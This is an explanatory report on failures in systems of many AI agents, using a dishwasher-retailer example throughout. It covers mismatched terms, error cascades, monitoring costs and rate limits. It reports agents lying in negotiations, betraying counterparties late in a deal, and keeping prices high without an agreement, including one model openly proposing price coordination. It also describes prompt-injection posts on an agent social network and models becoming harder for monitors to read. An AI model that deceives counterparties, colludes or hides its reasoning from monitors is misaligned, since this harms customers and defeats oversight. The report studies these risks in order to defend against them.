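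The factors overlap, and Hammond and colleagues do not consider the list complete. They wrote in early 2025, when groups of advanced agents were still rare, so some of the factors are based on theory or on the behaviour of simpler software. The evidence is better for some specific failures than for the classification as a whole.

### One field name with two meanings

Suppose the retailer and a supplier exchange orders through a form with a field called "delivery date". The retailer's agent uses it for the day the dishwasher reaches the customer, and the supplier's agent uses it for the day it leaves the warehouse. Both agents enter Thursday, so the customer takes that day off work, but the dishwasher doesn't arrive until Saturday.

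Within one company, a structured form prevents many misunderstandings because an empty field prompts a question. Here the field is full and the date is valid, so neither agent has a reason to ask. Reid and colleagues call this semantic divergence and give "deadline" and "authorised" as other words that firms may define differently. It can also defeat a spending control. If the retailer's limit is $10,000 including tax and the supplier quotes a "total" of $9,500 before 10% tax, the order passes the check but costs $10,450.

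Companies interpreted the same terms differently long before they had agents. With older ordering software, though, engineers from both firms usually had to agree on each field before the systems could exchange anything. Language models can interpret an unfamiliar form well enough for the firms to start trading at once, without anyone first asking what "delivery date" means.

Reid and colleagues recommend that firms define important terms in their agreement and that both agents confirm the terms of a deal before committing to it. The confirmation should describe the event instead of repeating the field name. For example, "The machine arrives at the customer's home on Thursday" would expose a difference in how the agents interpret "delivery date" that "delivery date: Thursday" would hide. Reid and colleagues explain how such mismatches arise but give no measured rates, so it is unclear how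 often they occur.

### Deceptive bargaining

A retailer tells its purchasing agent to get the best price for 30 dishwashers. The agent falsely tells the supplier that a competitor has offered $450 per machine. It had no instructions about lying, and the false claim served its goal of getting the best price. Game theorists call a claim "cheap talk" if making it does not directly affect the speaker's payoff.

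Reid and colleagues describe two further strategies. In a last-mile betrayal, an agent behaves honestly until the stakes are high. It might deliver ten orders of $500 on time and then keep a $50,000 advance payment. In policy exploitation, an agent finds a weakness in how the other agent bargains. If a supplier's agent always settles halfway between its list price of $500 and the buyer's opening offer, the buyer's agent can lower the final price from $450 to $400 by opening at $300 instead of $400.

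The evidence comes mostly from simulations. Reid and colleagues cite simulations of trading and investment in which agents bargained in bad faith, and an experiment in which more capable agents obtained significantly better terms from weaker ones. They also cite tests based on the party game Werewolf, in which some players secretly work against the rest. Agents in the deceiving role won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. This suggests that agents are poor at detecting deception, but it does not show how often a purchasing agent would lie, because Werewolf requires some players to deceive.

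Companies have started to use agents to negotiate. The software company Pactum supplies agents that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits, but people still negotiate for the suppliers.

The retailer can require its agent to attach a record to every factual claim, so that software blocks any mention of a competing offer that is not on file. It can also have a person approve large deals. The retailer needs shared infrastructure to protect itself against the other side's claims. For example, a bank could certify that a buyer has enough money for an order without revealing the balance, and a marketplace could let either party cancel within 24 hours. Without such measures, the retailer's agent should disregard unsupported claims.

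### How prices stay high without an agreement

Suppose two retailers sell the same dishwasher, which costs each of them $400. Each week, each retailer's agent chooses a price of $600 or $525. The table shows the weekly profits.

| | Retailer B charges $600 | Retailer B charges $525 |
|---|---|---|
| **Retailer A charges $600** | Each sells 50 and earns $10,000 | A sells 10 and earns $2,000; B sells 100 and earns $12,500 |
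| **Retailer A charges $525** | A sells 100 and earns $12,500; B sells 10 and earns $2,000 | Each sells 60 and earns $7,500 |

If the agents set prices only once, each does better at $525 whatever the other does. Both therefore charge $525, and customers benefit.

The calculation changes when the agents meet every week. Suppose both charge $600, and each expects the other to respond to a price cut by charging $525 from the next week onwards. An agent that cuts its price gains $2,500 in the first week and then loses $2,500 in every later week. Whether the cut pays depends on how much the agent values future profit. If it values a dollar next week at δ times a dollar today, keeping the high price is at least as good when

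δ ≥ (profit from undercutting − profit at the high price) / (profit from undercutting − profit at the low price).

Here the threshold is (12,500 − 10,000) / (12,500 − 7,500), or 0.5. An agent that values next week's profit at more than half of this week's will keep charging $600. The agents don't need to exchange messages, because each can see the other's price.

The calculation shows that high prices can last, but not that agents will reach them. Two agents that both charge $525 every week also have no reason to change their price. Experiments are needed to find out which outcome occurs.

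Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents compete as sellers over 300 rounds. In each round, an agent received both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, along with notes it had written earlier. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

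The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts, and both led to prices above the competitive level. The prompt that repeated the profit goal led to higher prices than the one with a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. With the first prompt, profits came close to what a monopolist would earn.

Fish and colleagues also tested whether the prospect of retaliation affected the agents' pricing. They reset runs to an earlier round and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices, which fits the reasoning in the two-retailer example.

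The models still priced above the competitive level after two years of progress. When the main experiment was repeated in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt, the average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly, in units where the product costs 1 to make. Prices and profits were both about 22% above the competitive level.

Other experiments show that the effect depends heavily on which agents compete. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They made the agents patient or short-sighted by varying the period, set in the prompt, over which the agents were to maximise profit.

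| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one older learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

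These results are reassuring for a marketplace where 20 sellers offer the same dishwasher, but less so for a specialised part with two or three suppliers. Using different models may not help, since the smaller model tended to follow the larger one's price. Fish and colleagues also found that agents with two different prompts kept prices above the competitive level.

The way a firm connects the model to the market also affects prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied identical products, where the cheapest seller gets every customer and most older learning algorithms end up pricing close to cost. Language-model agents that saw the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every round could keep prices high. Agents that saw summaries of their own profits and updated a range of prices only periodically moved towards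 competitive prices when they faced each other. An auditor who reads only the prompt and the model's name would miss this difference.

All of these markets were simulated. The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software that did not use language models became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) could not observe which stations had adopted it, so they inferred this from changes in how stations set prices. According to Keppo and colleagues' summary of the study, margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted the software. Reid and colleagues put the rise at roughly 36% for markets with two or three stations, while a 2020 working version of the study gave 28% for markets with two, so the size of the rise is less certain than the pattern. Margins are only part of the price, so drivers did not pay 36% more for petrol.

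Agents can also collude openly. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the testing company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common price levels to rival agents in a simulated vending business and later noted that its coordination had worked. A marketplace could detect this by reading agents' messages, but that method would not work for the two retailers' agents, which send none.

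Competition law in most countries prohibits agreements to fix prices but generally allows a firm to observe a rival's price and respond. The retailer might therefore break no law by leaving its agent's price at $600, and it would earn more. Because deployers have little reason to look for the problem, Reid and colleagues recommend that marketplaces monitor for prices that move together. Deployers still have some reason to check, because regulators are watching. Fish and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official who said in May 2026 that "the model did it" is not compliance. Before deployment, the retailer can run its pricing agent against a copy of itself and see where prices settle. It can also tell the agent not to collude, since Keppo and colleagues found that agents respond to this instruction.

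### Exhausting a shared resource

Suppose a supplier runs a free stock-checking service that can answer 10,000 queries a day, and 20 retailers' agents use it. Each agent gets fresher information by checking more often. If each makes 1,000 queries, the service stops at midday and nobody can check stock in the afternoon. If one retailer limits its own agent's queries, it gets less information, and the service still runs out because the other agents continue.

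Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim to study such problems. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining stock then doubles, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below five tons, the fishery collapses.

Each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely, for a total of 120 tons over the 12 months. If each takes 12 tons a month, the stock falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and the lake is empty in the third. Each agent ends up with 32 tons.

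The researchers tested 15 models on the fishery and two equivalent problems, a shared pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o did best and preserved the resource for the full year in 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 46.7%. Many smaller models never succeeded. When the researchers added a selfish newcomer to a group of GPT-4o agents, the success rate fell to 33.3%. Communication reduced overuse by 21%. Prompting agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did also helped.

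*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery with three runs per set-up. It confirmed that large models could sustain the fishery and that smaller ones failed without the extra prompt. In groups that mixed models, a stronger model could lead a weaker one to fish more sustainably. This is encouraging for settings where different firms use different models, although the mixed groups combined only DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini.

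Newer models still fail when the resource is scarce. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a stricter fishery where an agent that cannot obtain seven units a round drops out. When fish were plentiful, every agent survived all 12 rounds in 52.5% of runs. The rate was 75% when agents could write and vote on binding rules, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the two scarcer versions, the rate was 5% or less, with or without such rules.

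Rehm's 52.5% and GPT-4o's earlier 53.3% measure different things, despite being close. Piatti and colleagues counted a run as a success if the resource survived. A closer equivalent in Rehm's study is a completed run with at least one agent still active, which the groups achieved 72.5% of the time when fish were plentiful. The models, rules and scenarios also differ, so comparing the two studies does not reliably measure progress.

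Better reasoning does not reliably make agents more cooperative. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which reasoning models more often refused to punish others when doing so reduced their own payoff, and contributed less to the common good. Agents that reason alike can also fail to coordinate. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests such agents when they act at the same moment without communicating. When they had to divide targets between them, they tended to pick the same one and get nothing. Prompting them to predict each other helped only partly, because their predictions were right about 30% of the time in these tasks, compared with more than 90% when all of them had to pick the same target. In a version of GovSim without communication, agents prompted to predict the others had a total harvest of 207. The total was 400 when the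 prompt instead had each agent work out a division of labour from its public role and the shared situation.

The supplier that runs the stock-checking service can give each retailer 500 queries a day and charge for more, even if the retailers' agents do not become more cooperative. The economist Elinor Ostrom found in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that communities often preserved real fisheries and pastures through monitoring, agreed limits and penalties that rose with repeated offences. A service that handles every query in software can enforce such limits more cheaply than a fishing village can. Such limits work only if somebody controls access, and nobody does for many resources on the open web.

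### False identities and reputation

A retailer that cannot verify an unknown seller might check how earlier buyers rated it. Suppose the seller has 40 genuine ratings, of which 20 are good. If it then creates 160 agents under different names and each leaves a good rating, the share of good ratings rises from 50% to 90%. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, in which one party pretends to be many.

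Agents make fake reviews cheaper to produce, since each false identity can hold conversations, make small purchases and build up a plausible history. Reid and colleagues cite an investigation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that found more than 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 identifiable human owners, or roughly 88 agents per owner. The number of agents is therefore a poor guide to the number of people behind them, although this ratio does not prove deception, because a person may openly run many agents.

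The main remedy is to tie every agent to a verified owner and count each owner once. The seller's 160 false ratings would then count as one, and its score would be 21 out of 41, or 51%. Verified ownership also makes it harder for a seller with a bad record to return under a new name. However, nobody can require every agent on the open web to have a verified owner, and identity checks cost money and reduce privacy. Some partial systems exist, such as Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026. It lets merchants and banks recognise that an agent made a purchase, but it does not tell a buyer whether a seller is honest.

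Even a genuine reputation only describes past behaviour, so it offers little protection against a seller that deals honestly at first and cheats later. The retailer can rely less on ratings by having a third party hold the payment until the goods arrive. It can also limit the size of its first order from any seller, however good the seller's ratings are.

### Old market problems or new ones

Reid and colleagues acknowledge that bad-faith bargaining, collusion and overuse of shared resources have well-studied counterparts among people. Sceptics can add that the German petrol stations raised margins with much simpler software, and that the effect of adding sellers in Keppo and colleagues' experiments largely follows standard economic theory. On this view, societies already have most of the remedies they need. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) takes this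 approach by adapting measures against human collusion to AI agents.

Those who see something new point to speed, copying and the lack of sanctions. Speed changes the incentives in the two-retailer example. If agents can change prices only once a week, an undercutting agent gains $2,500 before its rival responds. If the rival responds within an hour, and sales are spread evenly over the week, the gain is about $15. Faster responses therefore make high prices easier to sustain. But this argument applies to any automatic pricing software, not just language models.

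Agents can be copied, so thousands of firms can use the same model with nearly the same instructions, whereas two human managers usually differ in patience and judgement. Keppo and colleagues found that differences in patience and data weakened collusion but a difference in model size did not, which partly supports the concern that similar agents collude more easily. Copying also lets people create false identities with almost no effort.

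A court can fine an agent's owner, even though the agent itself does not fear dismissal or prison, and the usual rules on who is responsible for an agent's actions still apply. But the owner may not want the agent's behaviour or know about it. Cartel investigators often rely on messages between firms, or on a member who confesses in return for leniency, and neither exists when two pricing agents only monitor each other's prices. The law has generally tolerated high prices without an agreement, partly because people find them hard to sustain. If agents sustain them easily, customers will lose more money because of this tolerance.

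The argument that agents create new problems is therefore strongest for silent price coordination and false identities, because agents weaken assumptions behind existing rules. It is much weaker for shared resources and mismatched terms, because quotas and agreed definitions should work about as well for agents as for people.

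## How an error or a malicious instruction spreads from agent to agent

Suppose a retailer's agent misreads the delivery date in a supplier's message. A second agent then books a courier for the wrong date, a third schedules an installer for it and a fourth emails it to the customer. This is a cascade, in which a failure in one component causes further failures in connected components. In the cascades described here, one agent passes a mistake or an attacker's instruction to another. Agents that share a model can also fail together without any contact.

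### Errors along a chain

In the simplest case, each step uses the result of the one before. If *n* independent steps each succeed with probability *p*, they all succeed with probability *pⁿ*. A repair process with 20 steps that each succeed 95% of the time would therefore complete only about 36% of repairs correctly (0.95²⁰). For it to complete 95% correctly, each step would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

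Suppose the retailer adds a check after every step that catches and corrects 80% of errors. The error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of a correct repair rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If the check also wrongly changes 1% of correct results, that chance drops to 67%.

Errors at different steps are rarely independent in practice, for example because some repairs are harder than others. If each step succeeds 99% of the time on half of the repairs and 91% on the other half, the average is still 95%, but about 48% of repairs succeed instead of 36%. The 82% figure is probably too high when the checking agent runs on the same model as the agent it checks, because it will tend to miss the same errors.

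The formula also treats every error as permanent and equally serious, but a later agent may notice a wrong part number and correct it. Correction is less likely in long-term planning. Reid and colleagues point out that early planning errors compound over every later step, because nothing shows whether the plan was the best one.

### Errors across a network

One agent's output often goes to several others. Let R be the average number of agents to which each affected agent passes the fault:

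R = (agents that receive the output) × (chance that each accepts the fault) × (chance that the fault goes undetected).

R is the average number of agents that pick up a fault from one faulty agent. Epidemiologists use a similar number for infectious diseases. If five agents receive the faulty output and each accepts the fault 40% of the time, R is 5 × 0.4 = 2 without detection. If a monitor stops 60% of those faults before they take effect, R is 5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.8.

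When R is 2, one affected agent passes the fault to two more, those two pass it to four, and those four to eight. After five rounds, 63 agents have the fault. When R is below 1, each round is smaller than the last, and the expected total, including the first agent, is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R).

| Share of faults detected | R | Expected number of affected agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Grows until few unaffected agents remain |
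| 50% | 1 | No finite average in an unlimited network |
| 55% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 60% | 0.8 | 5 |
| 80% | 0.4 | 1.7 |

The total is very sensitive to detection near the threshold. Raising detection from 55% to 60% halves the expected number of affected agents.

These are averages, and individual cases vary widely. Even when R is 2, about one fault in nine dies out by chance. An organisation that has seen two or three faults die out can't conclude that its R is below 1.

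Real networks also differ from this model. They are finite, so growth slows as the fault keeps reaching agents that already have it. An agent may receive the same claim from several others, which makes it more likely to accept the claim. If an agent has an independent 40% chance of accepting each message, it has a 64% chance of accepting at least one of two messages and a 78% chance of accepting at least one of three. The true figure may be higher, since language models give up correct answers much more readily when their peers are unanimous. A fault can also stay in a shared file and affect an agent again after someone has corrected that agent.

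Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, built a model that includes some of these features. It represents the agents as a network in which each agent reads messages from certain others, and it tracks one false claim over repeated rounds of messages. The claim initially spreads if

β × ρ(A) > δ.

Here β is the chance that an agent takes up the claim from one sender in one round, and δ is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in that round. ρ(A), the spectral radius of the table of connections, measures how densely the agents are connected. If every agent reads messages from five others, ρ(A) is 5. An agent holding the claim repeats it for 1/δ rounds on average, so R becomes β × ρ(A) / δ. With β at 0.1, five senders and δ at 0.25, R is again 2.

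When Xie and colleagues fitted this model to experiments, δ was never above 0.025. The agents almost never dropped the false claim once they had accepted it, so even weakly connected agents would eventually spread it.

A fault can still spread through a short chain when R is below 1. Each agent in a chain passes its work to only one other, so in the simple model R cannot exceed 1. Xie and colleagues fitted a β of 0.92 for chains. If each agent accepts the fault with that probability, the fault has a 66% chance of reaching the sixth agent on the first pass.

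### Whether later agents repeat or correct an error

Xie and colleagues also tested how far a false claim travels in six common frameworks for building teams of agents. They placed a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the instructions of the agent that first received the work. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even though some of these teams included agents assigned to review the work or check its quality.

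In two of the frameworks, a coordinator assigns tasks to workers and collects the results. An error that started with the coordinator reached every agent in both frameworks, while one that started with a worker reached only 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other. A retailer with limited time should therefore check the coordinator's output before the workers' output.

The planted notice was a severe test because agents have good reason to trust their own instructions. When the researchers instead put a bare false claim in an ordinary message, it reached the final result in fewer than 12% of runs in most settings. They also found that later corrections had more errors to undo, with an average of 1.0 affected rounds for a correction at the second step and 3.9 at the sixth. This increase is almost inevitable because more rounds have taken place by then.

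Agents correct errors better when they can work out the answer themselves. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested chains of three agents on 673 multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer, an executor solved the problem after seeing that answer, and a critic reviewed the result. The chains used different combinations of GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

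On one set of exam questions, GPT-4o as planner gave 213 wrong answers in 526 attempts. Only 84 of the final answers were wrong, so the later agents must have corrected at least 129 of the planner's errors, or about 61%. The agents used a structured handoff, in which each received the earlier work in a consistent, validated format.

Later agents can also ruin a correct answer. Gemini alone answered 99.2% of the programming questions correctly. In a chain of two Gemini agents followed by GPT-4o, with simple handoffs, accuracy fell to 71.7%, close to the 69.3% that GPT-4o scored alone. GPT-4o had apparently replaced many correct answers with its own. With structured handoffs, the same chain scored 98.4%.

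Barrak's results only partly support the conclusions that errors compound in unstructured chains and that most lasting failures begin with the planner. Three GPT-4o agents with simple handoffs scored higher than one GPT-4o agent on all three sets of questions, so errors did not compound there. Barrak also blames the planner, which answers first, whenever all three agents are wrong, so a question that is too hard for any of the models counts as the planner's error. The finding that a strong first agent leads to better final answers is better supported, at least for multiple-choice questions.

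*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports that unsupported claims became less common along a chain of agents. The researchers ran 500 chains of two or three agents on topics such as vaccines and the Roman Empire, giving each agent the original question and all earlier answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for unsupported or false claims fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the third. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, possibly because later agents removed some correct details along with the false ones.

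This is weaker evidence for correction than it appears. The average score for GPT-5.3 exactly matches the average for all first agents, and the score for LLaMA-3-70B matches that for all third agents. The main runs therefore seem to have used the models in a fixed order, with LLaMA always last. The improvement may be because LLaMA makes fewer unsupported claims, not because a third agent corrects the first two. Running the same chains in reverse order would help separate these explanations.

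Agents may correct errors they can check and repeat errors they can't, which would reconcile the experiments. A model can solve a logic question again or recall how photosynthesis works, but it can't use its training to check whether a company has moved its data to a new source or a supplier has changed a delivery date. Most facts in the retailer's workflows are local facts like these. Agents should therefore pass on a reference to the original record along with each fact, so that software can recheck the fact before an agent acts, as with the retailer's spending limit. In the opening example, the courier's booking would then have had the correct date even though the first agent had misread it.

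### How the arrangement of agents affects errors

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four arrangements of several agents. They tested 260 combinations of arrangement, model and task, with the same tools and a matched computing budget. The tasks included financial analysis, web browsing, planning and software engineering. The table shows how much each arrangement multiplied errors in the record of its work, relative to a single agent, and how often it completed the task.

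| Arrangement | How the agents work | Error amplification | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | Agents work separately and software combines their outputs | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | Agents discuss the task with each other | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Centralised | A coordinator checks and combines the work | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | A coordinator directs agents that also talk to each other | 5.1 | 45.2% |

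The contrast between 17.2 and 4.4 suggests that a central check limits errors. But the independent agents never exchanged messages, so they could not have passed errors to each other. Their errors went straight into the combined output because nothing checked them. The 17.2 figure is evidence of what happens without checks and does not measure how errors spread between agents.

Error amplification is also a poor guide to final results. The centralised teams had more than four times the single agent's amplification but almost the same success rate. Once Kim and colleagues controlled for other factors, such as how efficiently the agents coordinated, amplification had no statistically significant effect on performance. Deployers should therefore count wrong final actions rather than errors in intermediate messages.

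Central checking reduced some errors. Agents forgot or omitted relevant information in 15.8% to 25.2% of single-agent runs, compared with 8.3% of centralised ones. Hybrid teams made more numerical errors than single agents because rounding mistakes spread between agents. Coordination failures also occurred in 12.4% of hybrid runs.

The benefit depended even more on the task. Centralised teams did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could study revenue, costs and the market separately. Every team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on planning tasks where each step depended on the one before. Centralised teams also needed nearly four times as many turns as a single agent. The retailer might reasonably use a team to compare ten suppliers, but one agent to work through a complicated repair.

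### Instructions that spread through agents' messages

A prompt injection can spread the way an error does if it also gets an agent to repeat it in its output. Each agent that reads the output may then pass it on. The calculation of R still applies, but because the attacker chooses the wording, agents may be much more likely to accept the injection than an ordinary mistake. The attacker can also keep trying until one version works.

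Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, offers some evidence of how common such attempts are. Riegler and Gautam (2026), in *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, collected 19,802 posts over 72 hours in January 2026, nearly half of all posts on the site at the time. They found that 506 posts (2.6%) contained instructions aimed at agents that might read them. One account wrote 60 of these posts, nearly all identical, which asked other agents to upvote them and follow certain accounts.

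The 506 are only attempts. Riegler and Gautam call the manipulation techniques effective but did not measure how many agents obeyed or repeated an instruction. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate R for Moltbook. Upvotes don't show whether the attempts succeeded, because they could come from real agents, manipulated votes or both.

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study, covering 27,269 agents and 137,485 posts over nine days. Hostile posts received six times as much engagement as normal ones, which suggests that they reached more readers. Prompt injection made up only 3.7% of the attacks, compared with 31.9% for social engineering, which relies on persuasion. A filter that looks only for hidden commands would therefore miss many attacks. However, 88.8% of comments were shallow and only 4.1% of interactions were reciprocal, so a high volume of posts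 does not mean that agents influence each other much.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* warns that a single injected instruction could spread through an entire network of agents, because each agent's output becomes another's input. This description of the mechanism is sound, but the Moltbook counts do not show that an instruction spread this way there. Most companies' agents are also less free than Moltbook's to read strangers' text and publish their own.

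A company can restrict both. Splitting reading and acting between two agents, as the retailer can do for complaints, also reduces R, because the first agent passes on only an order number and a fault type, which cannot carry an instruction. Filters for suspicious text reduce R too, but less reliably, since an attacker can reword the text.

### The race between spread and response

Once a fault starts to spread, the damage depends on how quickly agents pass it on and how quickly something stops them. Suppose the retailer has 200 agents and a fault spreads with R at 2. If agents pass on work every minute, then under the simple model the fault would reach all 200 in about seven minutes, so a person who opens an alert after 15 minutes would be too late to prevent that.

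| Agents pass on work | Response after | Affected agents |
|---|---|---|
| Every minute | 15 minutes | All 200 |
| Every five minutes | 15 minutes | 15 |
| Every minute | 2 minutes | 7 |
| Every five minutes | 2 minutes | 1 |

The retailer can slow the spread with a rate limit, which caps how many messages an agent may send or actions it may take in a given time. In the table, slower handoffs give a person enough time to limit the fault to 15 agents. The limit also slows legitimate work, so the retailer would not want one on every agent.

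Limiting the number of recipients lowers R. If each agent may send its output to only two others instead of five, R falls from 2 to 0.8 and the fault will probably die out by itself. Limiting the speed of messages does not change R, so if every message eventually gets through and nobody responds, the fault still reaches nearly every agent, only later.

The retailer has to base the limits on its agents' normal behaviour. Suppose a repair agent usually sends 20 messages an hour and has never sent more than 60. A limit of 80 would not disturb its ordinary work but would stop it if it suddenly flooded the network. The limit would not catch an error that spreads through ordinary messages at the ordinary rate, such as a wrong delivery date. As with spending, the retailer also needs a limit on the whole group, because 200 agents could each stay just below their own limit and still flood the network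 together.

Riegler and Gautam saw no sign of rate limiting on Moltbook. They recommend adding it and automatically flagging any account that posts identical text more than three times. The flag would have caught the account with 59 duplicate posts, but not one that reworded each copy.

A circuit breaker is an automatic limit that slows or stops activity when a measurement crosses a threshold. For instance, the retailer could pause all outgoing orders if agents changed more than 30 delivery dates in ten minutes. The breaker doesn't have to identify the cause. It will sometimes stop legitimate work, for example when agents reschedule 40 deliveries because of a storm, so someone must be able to restart the system quickly.

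### Which agents need automatic detection

A breaker that counts actions can miss a single serious mistake. Real-time failure detection is automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour as it happens, flags anything abnormal, and either halts the agent or passes the case to a person. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, researchers and civil-society groups, describes it in *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025).

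The report bases the need for detection on three factors: how serious a failure could be (stakes), how easily someone could undo it (reversibility), and what the agent's design lets it do (affordances). An agent with lasting memory and a free choice of tools has more affordances than one that follows a fixed workflow. The table applies these factors to three of the retailer's agents.

| Agent | Stakes | Reversibility | Affordances | Sensible monitoring |
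|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises product reviews | Low | Staff can correct a summary | No memory, one source | Review a sample each week |
| Issues refunds | Money and customer data | Payments are hard to recover | Fixed tools | Check every refund before payment |
| Coordinates other agents | Depends on the tasks it assigns | Mixed | Chooses tools, keeps memory, starts agents | Monitor throughout and pause automatically |

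No single check catches every failure, so Partnership on AI recommends checks before an action, during it and across several steps. For example, an $80 refund may look fine on its own, but a check across steps could reveal that the agent has refunded the same customer six times.

The three factors describe an agent's own actions, but in a cascade it also matters which agents use its output. The agent that summarises reviews seems harmless, but once the purchasing agent uses its summaries to choose products, an injected instruction in a review could affect a $15,000 order. The retailer should therefore grade each agent by the most serious action that depends on its output, and regrade them all whenever someone connects another agent.

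Monitoring can cost about as much as the agents themselves, according to Partnership on AI. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, describe one way to reduce this cost. Anthropic's filters for harmful model outputs originally added 23% to computing costs. The company cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a full analysis only on what the light check flagged. A retailer could do the same with agents' messages, but any fault the light check missed would not get the full analysis.

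Restricting agents in advance is usually cheaper than monitoring them and works even when nobody is watching, so some engineers prefer it. But Srikumar and Nguyen argue that restrictions alone work only against failures somebody has predicted. The retailer could predict that an agent might overspend, but perhaps not that it would book 40 installers for the wrong day. It makes sense to use restrictions for known dangers and monitoring for the rest.

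### Overloaded reviewers

An automatic monitor that passes cases to people leaves them with part of the problem. Srikumar and Nguyen report that cybersecurity analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. Reviewing agents can be harder because it may require specialist knowledge. For example, someone who checks a bank's agent has to decide whether its judgement about a customer was defensible or discriminatory.

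Cascades make human oversight harder because each affected agent can trigger its own alert. Suppose a reviewer can handle 20 alerts an hour and normally receives ten. If a cascade raises that to 60, the backlog grows by 40 an hour. After three hours, a new alert has 120 others ahead of it and waits six hours for review. Reid and colleagues warn that oversight can saturate faster than people can intervene.

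Hiring a second reviewer would not solve this. Software can group the alerts by common origin, so that the reviewer sees one wrong delivery date instead of 180 separate problems. It can also hold irreversible actions, such as payments, until someone has reviewed them. If the software instead lets actions through whenever the reviewer is busy, they go unreviewed when review matters most.

Grouping requires records of which agent passed what to whom. *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, a later report summarised by Partnership on AI, found that the frameworks in use do not consistently produce the records companies need for monitoring. A deployer should test for these records before buying by planting a harmless false fact and trying to trace it from the final output back to its source.

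Data & Society's report *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) mainly argues that agents require more than humans in the loop. It distinguishes three practices of human oversight: auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time and steering the agent while it works. Only monitoring and steering can interrupt a cascade already under way, though auditing can prevent the next one. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* notes that detection took at least several days in the mid-2026 incidents in which AI models under test attacked outside systems.

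### Models that are harder to monitor

Many companies use one language model to monitor another. The monitor reads the agent's actions and often its written reasoning, which can reveal a bad plan before the agent carries it out. The UK AI Security Institute calls how well this works "monitorability". Its *Technical primer* (2026) explains that effective monitoring can detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies, and then trigger automatic safeguards or human review.

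On 2 December 2026, UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of these changes came faster than the institute had anticipated.

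A modest drop in detection can be enough to let a fault keep spreading. In the network with five recipients and 40% acceptance, R is 0.8 when the monitor catches 60% of faults. If a new model's reasoning is less informative and the monitor catches only 45%, R rises to 1.1 and the fault can keep growing. These numbers are illustrative. The institute tested whether monitors catch individual models, not how often they stop an error between agents. A monitor can also spot a wrong delivery date without reading any reasoning.

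Deployers should still avoid relying on one model's ability to understand another, and should repeat their monitoring tests whenever they change the model. Caps on recipients, fixed message fields and lookups of original records do not depend on readable reasoning, so they should work equally well after a model change.

### Undoing a cascade

After the agents have stopped, the retailer has to correct everything that relied on the error. It can do this through rollback, which means restoring a system to an earlier state. Suppose an agent misread the delivery date at 9:00, staff noticed at noon, and the system saves its state every hour. If the 9:00 copy already contains the wrong date, the retailer must return to the 8:00 copy and lose four hours of work, most of it unrelated to the mistake.

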